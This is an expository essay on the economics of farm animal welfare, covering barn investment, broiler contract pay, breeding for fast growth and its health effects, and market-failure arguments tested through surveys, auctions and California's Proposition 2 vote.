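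Few farmers have adopted hoop barns, though competition would push them towards group housing if those figures held on ordinary farms. The budget assumes equal labour costs in both systems, and its hoop barns held only 52 sows each. Producers in a survey cited by Schulz and Hadrich also feared that something would go badly wrong in group pens, where workers can't feed and watch each sow separately. An experienced farmer may do better than they expect. Brent Hershey, a Pennsylvania pig producer, told Sentient (*Senate Ag Committee Set to Spare This Animal Welfare Law, for Now*) that giving his sows more room cost about $4 per pig produced over ten years, and that health and conception rates improved.

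### Buildings that outlast the decision

Schulz and Hadrich put the stall barn at about $20 million. The owner typically pays a fifth of that and borrows the rest over 10 to 15 years. By their figures, he then owes the bank nearly $1.8 million a year, regardless of pig prices. A new barn produces no pigs for almost two years. Somebody will probably keep using it for 20 or 30 years, even if the first owner sells it, so a farmer's choice of stalls in 2015 may still determine how sows live in 2040.

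An owner can't recover the money spent on a barn by stopping production, so he does better to keep producing as long as the price covers feed, wages and other running costs, even if it doesn't cover the building. This is one reason prices can stay below the full cost of production for some time. A temporary premium for better housing is also of little use to him. If he has a fifteen-year loan, he needs a buyer who will pay the premium for the whole term, and few buyers will commit for that long.

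### Farmers who don't own their animals

Contract farmers, called growers, raise most American broilers for integrators, companies that own the animals, feed and slaughterhouses. The integrator chooses the breed, feed and medicines, decides how many chicks go into the shed, and sends a crew to collect the birds when it wants them. The grower provides the shed, heating, labour and usually the bedding, and decides how often to walk through the flock, how quickly to kill a bird that can't recover, and how carefully to manage the air and litter.

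Growers commonly receive a base rate per pound of live chicken, adjusted by a ranking against others who delivered birds at about the same time. Farmers call this a tournament. In its simplest form:

pay per pound = base rate + (group's average cost per pound − grower's own cost per pound)

The costs in the formula are mainly the chicks and feed that the integrator supplied. With an invented base rate of 6 cents a pound and an invented group average cost of 40 cents, a grower whose birds cost 39 cents a pound receives 7 cents, and one whose birds cost 41 cents receives 5. For a flock weighing 150,000 pounds, the first grower is paid $10,500 and the second $7,500. Luck also affects the result, since one grower may receive weaker chicks than another.

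The tournament rewards a grower for preventing late deaths, but not for relieving pain that doesn't slow growth. He pays for fuel and fresh litter himself, and he can't give the birds more room unless the integrator sends fewer of them, and then he would have fewer pounds to sell. Contracts for fattening pigs more often pay a fixed fee for each pig space, sometimes with bonuses for low mortality and feed efficiency, but the pig company still generally decides how many animals arrive.

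Debt weakens the grower's position further. He may borrow for ten or fifteen years to build sheds that are useful for little except chickens, while his contract with the integrator covers a much shorter period. If only one integrator operates nearby, he can hardly refuse its terms. The integrator therefore makes the main decisions about welfare, and it competes with other integrators to sell chicken.

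### When producers would all gain from a common rule

People often describe competition over animal welfare as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by choosing the worse option whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone chose the better one. That is sometimes right. Let *c* be the extra cost of better housing per dozen eggs, *v* what the farmer himself would pay to have his hens live better, and *r* the rise in the egg price if every farm switched. Producers face a prisoner's dilemma when:

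v < c < v + r

The first inequality means that a farmer loses by switching alone, because the price does not change. The second means that he gains if all farmers switch together. With *c* at 24 cents and *v* at 5, he is 19 cents worse off if he switches alone. If a common rule raised the price by 22 cents, he would be 3 cents better off and should support it. If the price rose by only 10 cents, he would be 9 cents worse off and should oppose the rule, even though he cares about his hens. He would then be under ordinary competitive pressure, and producers could not make themselves better off by agreeing to switch together.

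A farmer who doesn't care about the hens (*v* = 0) gains only if the price rises by more than the cost. This can happen for a while if a space rule forces farms to keep fewer hens, because shoppers keep buying eggs when the price rises. In the long run, new barns tend to bring the price back towards cost, leaving his profit about where it began. Competition isn't trapping such farmers into using cages, because they would gain nothing lasting even if they all gave up cages together.

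Whether a common rule protects producers depends largely on whether it covers their foreign competitors. Van Horne and Bondt estimate that European rules on cage space and furnished cages account for about 8 percent of the cost of European eggs. Egg powder, unlike fresh eggs, is cheap to ship. Producing a kilogram of powder cost €5.95 in the European Union in 2021 and €4.93 in Ukraine, where most hens had 400 to 450 square centimetres each. Import duties of €1.37 a kilogram kept Ukrainian powder more expensive than European powder in Germany. Without such duties, foreign producers could undercut European farms, the price could not rise by *c*, and the common rule would leave producers worse off.

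Producers who have already paid for better housing may gain from a rule that others oppose. According to Sentient, about 27 percent of American pork producers meet California's standard for sow housing or are working towards it. Many of them want to keep the standard, while the National Pork Producers Council, the industry's main lobby, wants Congress to override it. Such a rule would protect these producers from cheaper competitors but impose new costs on the others, so the industry as a whole is not in a prisoner's dilemma.

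### Farms that charge more

Farms whose customers pay extra for better treatment are an exception. They have left the market for uniform eggs and sell eggs that buyers can tell apart from the rest, usually by a label. The exception lasts only while the premium covers the extra cost, and the premium tends to fall as more farms enter the niche.

American egg producers surveyed by Caputo (2023) expected cage-free eggs to bring in 8 percent more revenue on average, but expected costs to rise by at least 8 to 19 percent, depending on the type of expense. They were more willing to switch if a buyer offered a cost-plus contract, which covers the farm's costs and adds a set profit. HSI (2024), an animal protection organisation that supports cage-free farming, surveyed producers in Latin America and Asia for a study of cage-free farms with 1,000 to 10,000 hens. Many producers, particularly in Asia,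 were not making a profit.

### Companies that could afford it

The argument that competition keeps a farm from raising welfare fits a family with 120 sows better than a company with five million hens. Van Horne and Bondt report that the twenty largest American egg producers, each with more than five million hens, hold more than 80 percent of the sector. About five companies controlled half of American chicken production by the mid-1990s. Fraser notes in an FAO paper that the chicken industry made a profit in only five years of the 1970s, but that profits became higher and steadier after it consolidated. If low profits were the only reason for crowding, companies should have given the birds more room once profits recovered, but nothing in Fraser's account suggests that they did.

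Recent egg prices make the objection stronger. Ibarburu estimates that a dozen caged eggs was worth an average of $1.83 to the farm from 2020 to 2025, more than twice what it cost to produce in 2026. In 2025, the average was $3.13. A company that kept its flock free of bird flu in those years could have paid an extra 24 cents a dozen many times over. These high prices show that margins in the egg industry are not always thin. High prices during a shortage don't prove that companies were fixing them, and the consumer groups' complaints of price gouging that Agriculture Dive reported during an earlier outbreak are only accusations.

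Shops and packers may also be able to pay. Quartz (2026) reports that farmers received 37.6 cents of each dollar shoppers spent on eggs in early 2026, down from a record 82.8 cents in 2025. The Humane League says that cage-free eggs often cost $1 to $2.50 more in shops, several times the difference on the farm. Packing and selling a separate product in smaller quantities accounts for some of the gap, but the group blames mark-ups for much of it.

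A company that can afford better conditions may have no financial reason to provide them. Bollard told Patel that the meat industry is a commodity business that has invested only in lowering prices or raising output. As an example, he said that workers castrate piglets with a knife and no pain relief, although an injection with the same effect was easy to develop.

Competition explains why a small farm or a contract grower can't do much alone. It is a weaker excuse for a large integrator, which in a profitable year could pay for more space and stay in business. Campaigners may also find such a company easier to influence, because it has the money to change and a few managers can decide how millions of animals are kept.

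## How breeding for yield changed the animals

Competition has shaped the animals as well as their housing. A poultry company whose birds need more feed per kilogram of meat has higher costs than its rivals, so it has reason to buy the most efficient breed. Since the 1940s, breeders have changed chickens' bodies so much that some of their health problems would remain even if farmers gave the birds far more room.

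### How breeders choose

*Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry* dates the modern broiler industry to the "Chicken of Tomorrow" contest, which began in 1945. Breeders crossed the winning lines to make the first commercial hybrids, and breeding became a separate business. Goga and Roberts (2025), in *Concentration and competition from global to local*, count 26 substantial broiler breeding companies worldwide in 1981. By 2020 mergers had left two, which supplied more than 90 percent of the world's breeding stock. The two are Tyson, the American meat company that owns the Cobb breed, and EW Group, the German family firm that owns Aviagen and its Ross breeds.

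These companies measure and select birds in pedigree flocks. The selected birds' descendants multiply over several generations, so a change takes about four years to reach ordinary farms. Integrators buy the parents or grandparents of their broilers, often under licence. Goga and Roberts say that a commercial producer can't compete without one of the main breeds.

Feed makes up 60 to 70 percent of the cost of raising broilers, so buyers pay close attention to feed conversion, the kilograms of feed a bird eats for each kilogram it gains. In *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding* (2023), Neeteson, Avendaño and colleagues, who work for Aviagen, calculate that a company slaughtering a million 2.5-kilogram birds a week saves about 2,600 tonnes of feed a year if it uses 0.02 kilograms less per kilogram of bird.

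A breeder can rank birds by a score that combines many traits:

score = a × growth + b × feed efficiency + c × leg strength + …

The numbers a, b and c reflect how much the breeder cares about each trait. If c is zero, legs can still get worse, because some of the genes that make a bird heavier also harm its legs. Standard genetic theory gives the size of the effect over a few generations:

change in the ignored trait = genetic correlation × change in the selected trait

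Neeteson and colleagues report a correlation of 0.24 between live weight and leg defects in one group of Aviagen's birds. If breeders raised weight by two genetic standard deviations (a measure of how much birds in a flock differ by inheritance) and ignored legs, the inherited tendency to leg defects would rise by about half a standard deviation. Breeders lose sales if their birds die young or inspectors reject the carcasses, so they have a financial reason to work on those problems. But a bird that is in pain and still reaches slaughter weight usually sells for the full price.

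### Three strains on the same feed

In an experiment published in 2014, Martin Zuidhof and his colleagues at the University of Alberta measured how much selection had changed chickens. They raised 180 chicks from each of three strains. Scientists had bred two of the strains without selection, one since 1957 and the other since 1978, and the third was a commercial Ross 308 from 2005. All the birds could eat as much of the same modern feed as they wanted.

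| Strain | Weight at 56 days | Fastest weekly growth (g per day) | Feed per gram of growth, to day 42 | Feed per gram of breast meat, days 22 to 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 23 | 2.88 g | 28.2 g |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 44 | 1.90 g | 17.0 g |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 104 | 1.67 g | 9.4 g |

At eight weeks the 2005 birds weighed 4.6 times as much as the 1957 birds. They also needed 42 percent less feed per gram of growth, although the 1957 birds scattered some of their feed, which exaggerates the gap. The reduction in feed per gram of breast meat was even larger because the breast muscles had grown faster than the rest of the body.

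The strains ate the same feed in the same pens, so the differences between them must come from their genes. An earlier experiment, *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* (2003), used feeds typical of each year and attributed 85 to 90 percent of the change in growth to genetics and most of the rest to better feed.

Chickens have continued to get heavier since 2005. The National Chicken Council's *1925 to Present* (2022), a table the American trade group has since extended, gives an average slaughter weight of 2.28 kilograms in 2000 and 2.98 kilograms in 2024, both at 47 days of age.

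### Legs, hearts, bones and hunger

A fast-growing broiler can put on muscle before its bones and tendons can support it. Researchers score its walk from 0 (smooth) to 5 (unable to walk without using its wings or crawling). A bird that scores 3 has an obvious limp or unsteady step and often prefers to squat. Researchers usually assume that birds scoring 3 or more are in pain. Santos, Widowski and colleagues (2022), in *In pursuit of a better broiler*, cite experiments in which lame birds chose feed containing a painkiller, and others in which painkillers improved their walking.

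*Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, a survey of 51,000 British broilers, found that 27.6 percent walked poorly at about 40 days old and 3.3 percent could hardly walk. Santos and colleagues put the share of fast-growing birds that walk poorly at about 14 to 30 percent in recent studies. Infections and injuries also make birds lame, and *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* treats rapid growth as a risk that acts together with other causes. For example, a heavy bird moves less, so its legs get less of the exercise that would strengthen them.

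Larger muscles also need more oxygen. In some birds the blood vessels of the lungs can't carry the extra flow, so the right side of the heart has to work harder and may fail. Fluid then collects in the abdomen, a condition called ascites. In a comparison of two strains described in *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude*, the strain that gained more weight also had more deaths from ascites. Thin air worsens the oxygen shortage, so the difference may be smaller on lowland farms. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* cautions that rapid growth does not inevitably cause heart failure.

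Laying hens have a different problem, because breeders selected them for eggs. An eggshell contains about two grams of calcium. A hen that lays 264 eggs a year, the number in Bell's budget, puts more than 500 grams into shells, over twenty times what her skeleton holds. Most of it comes from her feed, but she also draws on her bones, which weakens them. Surveys of flocks near the end of laying commonly find that at least half the hens have fractured the keel, the ridge of the breastbone. Researchers still disagree about how much breeding contributes to these fractures. Hens in aviaries also break bones when they fall or fly into perches, so moving them out of cages doesn't solve the problem. A hen with a broken keel may keep laying, so the farmer has little financial reason to prevent the injury.

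The parents of broilers go hungry. Broilers die before they are old enough to breed, but their parents must live for more than 60 weeks with much the same genes for appetite and growth. If the parents ate freely, they would become too heavy to stay healthy and fertile, so farmers ration their feed. *Slow and steady wins the race* (Dixon, 2020) reports that while growing up they may get only a third of what they would choose to eat, and that they behave abnormally because of chronic hunger. Faster-growing lines need stricter rationing, according to *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers*. Farmers profit from rationing because it saves feed and produces more chicks, and the birds' hunger costs them nothing.

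### Fast and slow breeds side by side

Dixon raised 1,600 birds in Scotland, 400 from each of three fast-growing breeds and 400 from a slower one, the Hubbard JA757. All the birds had the same feed and space. She compared them at equal weights. The fast breeds reached 2.2 kilograms at about 35 days and the slower breed at 48.

Between 26 and 37 percent of the fast birds had a gait score of 3 or more, compared with 10 percent of the slower ones. The slower birds spent up to 13 percent of the lit hours on a perch, compared with at most 3 percent for the fast birds. Some fast birds kept trying to perch and lost their balance. Deaths and culls came to 5 percent in the slower breed and 7 to 11 percent in the fast ones. But the best of the fast breeds lost hardly any birds to lameness, so a buyer can do better for the animals without giving up fast growth.

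The gap was much smaller in *A comparison of fast growing broiler chickens with a slower-growing breed type*, which followed Ross 308 and Hubbard Redbro birds on commercial farms with higher welfare standards. The slower-growing Redbros had healthier legs, played more and died less often, but only about 1 percent of either breed scored 3 or more in the last week. Redbros took just 5.5 days longer to reach slaughter weight and were lighter at slaughter.

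Santos and colleagues in Canada timed how long chickens from 14 strains stayed standing in shallow warm water, which chickens avoid lying in. At about 2.1 kilograms, conventional birds stood about as long as the slowest-growing strains and longer than some strains in between. They were two weeks younger than the others at that weight, which may have helped them. At about 3.2 kilograms, sore feet were more common in conventional birds than in any of the slower-growing groups.

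Slower growth generally helps, but the benefit depends on how much slower the breed grows, how heavy the birds get and how well the farmer keeps them.

### What slower growth costs

Neeteson and colleagues publish expected results for Aviagen's own breeds at a weight of 2.5 kilograms. The table adds the cost of the extra feed, assuming a price of 35 cents a kilogram.

| Breed | Growth (g per day) | Days to 2.5 kg | Feed per kg of live bird | Extra feed cost per kg of live bird | Birds that die |
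|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross 308 | 66 | 38 | 1.53 kg | – | 3.5% |
| Rustic Classic | 57 | 44 | 1.68 kg | 5 cents | 2.5% |
| Ranger Classic | 49 | 51 | 1.80 kg | 9 cents | 1.9% |
| Ranger Gold | 44 | 57 | 1.87 kg | 12 cents | 1.7% |
| Rambler Ranger | 33 | 76 | 2.15 kg | 22 cents | 1.5% |

*Welfare of broilers on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023), an opinion for the European Food Safety Authority, recommends limiting growth to 50 grams a day. The Ranger Classic meets this limit but eats 18 percent more feed than the Ross 308. If feed is 60 to 70 percent of costs, the extra feed alone raises the cost of producing a kilogram of live chicken by about 11 or 12 percent. The birds also occupy the shed for 36 percent longer, which adds to building and labour costs, though fewer deaths save a little.

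The difference is larger for breast meat, because slower-growing breeds have smaller breasts. On the same figures, a kilogram of breast from a Ranger Classic takes about a third more feed. Dixon cites a press report that a retail premium of €1.50 per kilogram of breast meat, together with better prices for the rest of the bird, let a European farm switch without losing income. The report covers only that farm and is not a full study of costs.

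Neeteson and colleagues call the survival gap between their breeds, about two percentage points, very narrow. But the death rate of the Ross 308 is more than twice that of the Rambler Ranger, even though the Ross birds live half as long. Their environmental objection is stronger. They estimate that the less efficient breeds have a 30 to 40 percent higher environmental impact, mainly because the birds eat more.

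### What breeders have changed

Breeders now select for health as well as growth and meat. Neeteson and colleagues write that Aviagen has selected for leg health since the 1970s and refuses to breed from any bird with a visible leg defect. It began using hand-held X-rays in 1989 to find hidden defects in the shin bone, and in 1991 it began measuring oxygen in the blood to identify birds at risk of ascites. Since 2000 it has also raised siblings of its pedigree broilers in dirtier conditions to choose families that stay healthy on ordinary farms. A 2013 study for the European Commission found that broiler breeding companies gave welfare traits 18 to 33 percent of the weight in their breeding goals.

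Such selection can work because the genetic conflict between growth and health is fairly mild. Some birds are better than average on both, so breeders who value both can pick those birds. In Aviagen's data, inherited leg strength, survival and body weight all improved from 2005 to 2022. These are the company's own figures, but Canadian government records also show slaughterhouse inspectors rejecting fewer chickens for leg problems and ascites since 1995, although better farming accounts for part of that decline.

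Farmers can offset these gains by growing heavier birds, so a bird that walks better at a fixed weight may be no better off at slaughter. Bollard told Patel that the industry responded to evidence of pain in broilers by strengthening their legs and then making the birds heavier. Aviagen reports that its birds' gait improved between 2016 and 2022, but it measured them all at 2.3 kilograms, well below the current American slaughter weight. In Dixon's trial, the share of birds with a gait score of exactly 3 rose from 16 to 35 percent between 2.2 and 2.5 kilograms.

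Death rates among American chickens also give reason for doubt. They fell from 5 percent in 2000 to 3.7 percent in 2013, then rose to 5.9 percent in 2024, according to the National Chicken Council. Bollard suspects that breeders pushed growth too far again. But producers also cut back on antibiotics in these years, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Who asked for the changes

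Profit can explain much of breeders' work on legs, hearts and survival. Santos and colleagues cite an estimate that lameness and other skeletal disorders cost American producers more than $150 million a year. Aviagen began selecting for better legs decades before the European Union adopted its first law on broiler welfare in 2007. It began selecting against foot sores in 2008, possibly because of the new law, although feet without sores also sell for more in East Asia.

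Profit incentives have helped the hungry parent flocks much less. Neeteson and colleagues say breeders could reduce the parents' later growth and appetite, but only by giving up a great deal of growth in the broilers. Crossing slower-growing mothers with fast-growing fathers is cheaper and lets the mothers eat closer to their fill.

Buyers played a larger part in the shift to slower-growing broilers. European retailers and welfare schemes limit how fast the birds may grow. The Dutch Beter Leven label, for example, sets the limit at 45 grams a day. Food companies have made similar commitments. This gave breeders customers for birds that could not compete on price alone. Bollard says that France's largest chicken producer has agreed to move its two main brands to higher-welfare breeds.

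Law has done less so far. According to Bollard, the Danish government is encouraging the change and wants to ban the breeds with the worst welfare. Neeteson and colleagues cite the 2013 study's warning that legal control of breeding goals could slow progress or drive breeding companies abroad. That worry is reasonable for rules on breeders, but a country can instead regulate which birds its farms raise, wherever the breeder is based. Regulators would need good evidence on each breed, but *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* notes that breeding companies typically don't disclose how much weight they give each trait or how the birds' health has changed as a result.

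## What kind of market failure this is

Cages, crates and fast-growing breeds spread because they make food cheaper, which is not in itself a market failure. Economists use that term when buyers and sellers ignore a harm or a benefit, so that the result is worse than it could have been. Writers on farm animals apply it to three different problems: people who never eat eggs from caged hens may still hate the cages, people who care about the hens may leave others to pay for better housing, and the hens suffer whether or not anyone cares.

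### Distress, free-riding and the animal's own loss

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and that the price doesn't reflect. Lusk and Norwood give the example of a diner who eats pork from a farm that uses gestation crates. The diner's choice saddens people who abhor the crates, and neither the diner nor the farmer pays for their sadness. It is hard to say how far this argument should go. They point out that a neon yellow shirt may also upset passers-by, but few people would call that a market failure.

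People who care about hens can also fail to act on their concern. Better treatment of hens is a public good, a benefit that many people can enjoy at once and that nobody can withhold from those who don't pay. Suppose a million households would each pay $10 a year to end cages, and cage-free eggs would cost each household an extra $6 a year. If they all switched, each would be $4 better off. But a household that switches alone pays $6 and brings the end of cages one millionth closer, which is worth a thousandth of a cent to it. It therefore has good reason to buy the cheaper eggs and hope that others pay, which economists call free-riding.

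Harvey and Hubbard (2013), in *Reconsidering the political economy of farm animal welfare*, use the term "free-rider deficit" for the money people hold back because they can't count on others to pay too. In the example, the deficit is $10 million a year and the better eggs cost $6 million, so households would gain if they all paid. If each household valued the change at only $4, the deficit would be $4 million. Households would still hold back, but making them all pay would leave them worse off, so Harvey and Hubbard would not call this case a market failure.

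In both diagnoses, the hen matters only because people have feelings about her. If her own suffering counts, the externality is much larger, because she bears most of the harm from the cage and has no say in the sale of her eggs. McInerney would not call her suffering in itself a market failure, because he recognises only effects on people.

People who suffer from an externality can sometimes bargain with whoever causes it. In a draft passage on his blog, Marginal Revolution (*Does trade with animals remedy market failure?*, 2005), the economist Tyler Cowen considered whether animals could do the same. A dog in effect trades loyalty for care, even if it doesn't understand the bargain. Most farm animals can't show that they would make docile pets, and homes have room for only a limited number. They also can't offer the farmer anything in return for better treatment, because he already gets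 as much from them as he can and a factory farm hardly needs their cooperation.

### What happens when only people's losses count

Lusk and Norwood use invented figures to illustrate the effects of Proposition 2, a 2008 California ballot measure against battery cages. In their example, a ban costs people $75 million a year and improves the hens' lives by an amount worth $100 million. People care about hens and gain 25 cents for every dollar the hens gain, so the ban is worth $25 million to them.

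Suppose the state charges egg farmers $25 million a year for all the distress that cages cause people. Farmers would rather pay this than spend $75 million on new housing, so the hens stay in cages. Or suppose no one free-rides, and everyone who cares pays what uncaged hens are worth to them. They raise $25 million, which is $50 million too little. Either way, people's concern is fully counted, but the hens still go without an improvement worth $100 million a year to them.

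If people have no selfish reason to want a change, their concern brings it about only when:

concern per dollar of animals' gain × animals' gain > cost

With these figures, people would have to value each dollar of the hens' gain at more than 75 cents.

When the hens' gain counts too, the ban produces $125 million in benefits at a cost of $75 million. People still end up $50 million worse off because they bear the whole cost. Lusk and Norwood ask whether the hens could in principle compensate them, for instance by accepting cheaper feed. They conclude that people would lose even if the hens handed over $99 million of their gain, but this leaves out the $25 million people gain from the ban. With it included, people would come out about $24 million ahead.

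*Speciesism, altruism and the economics of animal welfare* (Lusk and Norwood, 2011) correctly states the general rule that compensation can work only if the animals' gain plus any selfish gain to people exceeds the cost. People's concern for the animals doesn't help meet this condition, because people who care about hens are sadder when the hens have to pay.

### Cowen's tax and subsidy

Cowen (2006), in *Market failure for the treatment of animals*, starts from the conventional view that only people's demand should determine what an animal's treatment is worth. In his model, there are two sectors, one of which treats animals better than the other. A competitive market puts too many animals in the worse sector because buyers and sellers there ignore the effect on animal lovers. Cowen proposes taxing the worse sector and subsidizing the better one.

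An example with invented numbers shows why he might want both a tax and a subsidy. A farmer earns $2 a year from a caged hen and $1 from an uncaged one, so the farmer chooses cages. Animal lovers lose the equivalent of 60 cents for each caged hen and gain 60 cents for each uncaged one. Once their feelings count, a caged hen is worth $1.40 and an uncaged hen $1.60, so the farmer's choice is wrong even if only human interests matter. A 60-cent tax on caged hens would not change that choice, because the farmer would still earn $1.40 from a caged hen and only $1 from an uncaged one. Adding a 60-cent subsidy for uncaged hens would raise the earnings from each to $1.60, and the farmer would switch.

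According to Lusk and Norwood, Cowen warned that a general tax on meat might reduce the number of farm animals without improving their lives, and could even push animals into uses that treat them worse. A subsidy tends to increase the number of animals in the better sector, which helps only if life there is good.

The model's result also depends on how much animal lovers care. If they gained or lost only 10 cents a hen, a caged hen would be worth $1.90 and an uncaged one $1.10, and the correct tax and subsidy would leave every hen in a cage. Cowen argues that his proposals hold up even for someone who compares animals' welfare directly with people's. He seems right about their direction, since the hen's own loss is a further reason to tax the cage, but counting that loss could justify a much larger tax.

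Harvey and Hubbard would subsidise shoppers who buy higher-welfare food instead of the farmers who produce it. The European Union spent nearly €70 million a year on animal welfare between 2000 and 2008, and 71 percent of it went to farmers. Harvey and Hubbard think payments to farmers can be counterproductive, because farms can't keep up higher standards for long unless people buy what they produce.

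### Comparing a label with a ban

Cowen assumes that animal lovers care what other people buy. Economists have tested this by comparing how much people would pay for a label with how much they would pay for a ban. A reliable label is enough for a shopper who cares only about her own eggs, but a ban should be worth more to her if she also cares what her neighbours eat.

In *Farm Animal Welfare*, Carlsson, Frykblom and Lagerkvist (2007) tested for a market failure by comparing the premium Swedish consumers would pay for food from a cage-free system with the premium they would pay if the law banned battery cages for everyone. They could not show that a market failure existed. In an earlier version, Lagerkvist, Frykblom and Carlsson (2003) reasoned that if researchers can't show an external effect, consumers are better off choosing how their food is produced. But a survey may miss an effect that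 exists, and leaving the choice to consumers may not be better for the hens.

Tonsor, Olynk and Wolf (2009), in *Consumer Preferences for Animal Welfare Attributes*, ran a similar test on gestation crates. They mailed surveys to 1,000 Michigan households and received 205 usable responses. Each respondent made eight hypothetical shopping choices, picking one of two pork chops or neither. The chops cost from $3.49 to $6.49 a pound and differed in farm size, country and sow housing. Some came from ordinary farms, some carried a label showing that the farmer had chosen not to use crates, and some came from a state or country that banned crates.

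On average, people would pay $2.11 a pound more for the labelled pork than for ordinary pork. For pork from a place with a ban they would pay 34 cents more, too little to distinguish from zero. A statistical model then sorted the respondents into four groups:

| Group | Share of respondents | Extra for labelled pork ($ per lb) | Extra for pork from a place with a ban ($ per lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
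| Pork enjoyers | 32% | 0.84 | −1.00 |
| Attribute conscious | 33% | 1.86 | −3.39 |
| Price conscious | 14% | −0.08 | 0.73 |
| Ban preferring | 20% | 3.13 | 5.62 |

*The figures for the price-conscious group are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.*

Only one group, about 20 percent of respondents, clearly valued a ban more than a label, which suggests they perceived an externality. Tonsor and colleagues conclude that banning crates would not generally improve consumers' welfare if shops sold reliably labelled pork.

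The two largest groups, however, would pay extra for pork from a farm without crates but wanted a discount on pork from a place that banned them, even though the sows live without crates in both cases. These respondents were probably expressing a dislike of bans, and someone who dislikes bans can still be upset by the crates on other farms. Lusk and Norwood also doubt that people can answer such questions well, because shoppers never choose between a label and a ban in a real shop.

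Tonsor and colleagues estimate that a ban would cost consumers 17 cents each time they shop, and that even the group that prefers a ban would lose. But their formula takes the logarithm of a sum that includes a positive term for every product on sale, so removing a product always counts as a loss, even for people who want it banned.

### An auction for sows

Survey respondents don't have to pay what they say they would, so Lusk and Norwood held an auction with real money. Participants bid on how animals would live, knowing they would never eat the products, so that their bids would reflect concern for the animals rather than for the taste or safety of food.

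The study used results from 288 people who lived in Dallas, Chicago and Wilmington, North Carolina, and received $65 to $85 for attending. After learning how farms differ in space, nests and other conditions, participants compared two farms and bid to move 1, 100 or 1,000 animals to the one they preferred. The choice was between crates and pasture for pigs, and between cages and an aviary with outdoor access for hens.

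After the bidding, the organisers drew one participant and one of that person's bids at random, and compared the bid with a secret price. If the bid was higher, the participant paid the secret price and the animals went to the better farm. Under this rule people do best to bid what the move is worth to them, because if they bid higher they may have to pay more than that, and if they bid lower they may miss a price they would have accepted.

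| Animals moved | Median bid | Average bid | Highest bid | Bids of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sow | $0.10 | $2.85 | $99 | 40% |
| 100 sows | $0.30 | $7.72 | $399 | 38% |
| 1,000 sows | $1.00 | $23.34 | $1,000 | 37% |
| 1,000 hens | $2.00 | $57.18 | $3,719 | 29% |

*Bids for sows also cover their offspring.*

The median bid to move 1,000 sows to pasture was $1. Participants knew that a sow has about 22 piglets a year for about four years, so that dollar would also have covered some 88,000 young pigs. The average bid was $23.34, but only 5 percent of participants bid more than that, and without them the average falls to $2.84.

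The median bid for 1,000 sows was only ten times the median bid for one, and the average bid was only about eight times as high. Many participants may have been paying for the satisfaction of doing something good, which economists call a warm glow, rather than a set amount for each animal. The high bids also cost less than they appear to, since the organisers could collect from only one person in each session. Still, when participants asked whether they would really have to pay, they were told they would.

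In their review, Lusk and Norwood take these results and the label tests to mean that free-riding is less of a problem in practice than in theory. But a public good benefits everyone, so its value is the sum of what everyone would pay. When Lusk and Norwood asked people hypothetically what they would pay to move every laying hen in the United States out of cages, the median bid was $2.25 and the average was $342. Across 222 million American adults, the median comes to about $500 million and the average to $76 billion. At the 24 cents a dozen that Matthews and Sumner found for an aviary, keeping all 284 million hens in the country at the time out of cages would have cost about $1.5 billion a year.

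Free-riding is either a minor problem or an enormous one, depending on whether a few high bids are counted in full. The high bidders decide the result of a cost-benefit analysis, because it adds up every dollar, but each has only one vote in a referendum.

### Voting against cages and buying the eggs

Californians eat about 300 eggs each a year, according to NC State (2022), so an extra 24 cents a dozen would cost each of them about $6 a year. Anyone who valued the end of cages at two or three dollars a year should have voted against Proposition 2. Yet Lusk notes in *Why don't people vote like they shop* that 63 percent of voters supported it at a time when 90 to 95 percent of the eggs Californians bought came from small cages. Scanner data that NC State cites put the cage-free share higher, at 14 percent.

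Differences between who votes and who shops can't fully explain the gap between how people vote and what they buy. In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) had the same people do both, with real food and real money. Participants first chose a snack from a selection that included some made with eggs from caged hens, then voted on whether to ban those snacks. In the basic version, about 80 percent of those who had picked a snack with caged eggs voted for the ban, according to the thesis *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*.

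Free-riding would produce such a gap between how people vote and what they buy. Someone who buys cage-free eggs pays the whole premium and helps very few hens, whereas a ban makes everyone pay and helps all the hens. A person can therefore consistently vote for a ban and buy caged eggs until it takes effect. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025) modelled this difference between private purchases and public votes and tested the model on Californian voting and egg-purchase data. They found that the gap depends on the price difference between caged and cage-free eggs and on how widely concern for animals varies among consumers.

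The price difference could produce a gap between how people vote and what they buy, even without free-riding. Before Proposition 2, cage-free eggs often cost twice as much as ordinary eggs in shops, according to Lusk and Norwood, although an aviary adds only about a third to the farmer's costs. Someone willing to pay 50 cents more a dozen would refuse a shop premium of a dollar but accept a law that added 24 cents. Voters in 2008 may not have expected to pay even that. Bovay and Sumner (2013) explain in *Voter and consumer evaluation of restrictions on farm animal management practices* that Proposition 2 had no legal force outside California without a further law, AB 1437. Until that law, shops could have sold caged eggs from other states.

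Other evidence counts against free-riding as the main cause. *A meta-analysis of consumer willingness to pay for farm animal welfare* (Lagerkvist and Hess, 2011) combined 106 estimates from 24 studies. People were willing to pay less when researchers suggested that the law would require better treatment. If people held back because they couldn't rely on others, a rule for everyone should have made them willing to pay more. Some may dislike compulsion, as many of the Michigan respondents seemed to.

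Many shoppers also know little about farms. Animal welfare is a credence good, a product quality that buyers can't check even after eating the food. Lusk and Norwood report that most consumers think farm animals live more freely than they do. Paul and colleagues found some support for the idea that people buy caged eggs believing they are cage-free, and some for a bandwagon effect, in which people vote for the side they think is popular. In the months before the vote on Proposition 2, when the news covered cages, demand for cage-free and organic eggs rose relative to ordinary eggs. But most shoppers kept buying caged eggs, so better information probably closes only part of the gap.

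Survey bias explains why people say they would pay much more for animal welfare than they do. Harvey and Hubbard take the results of Lagerkvist and Hess to imply premiums of 50 to 150 percent, while products marketed on animal welfare remain a niche. They point out that a respondent who says yes encourages shops to stock the product and can decide later whether to buy it. Survey bias can't account for Proposition 2, which was a binding vote, or for the votes on snacks.

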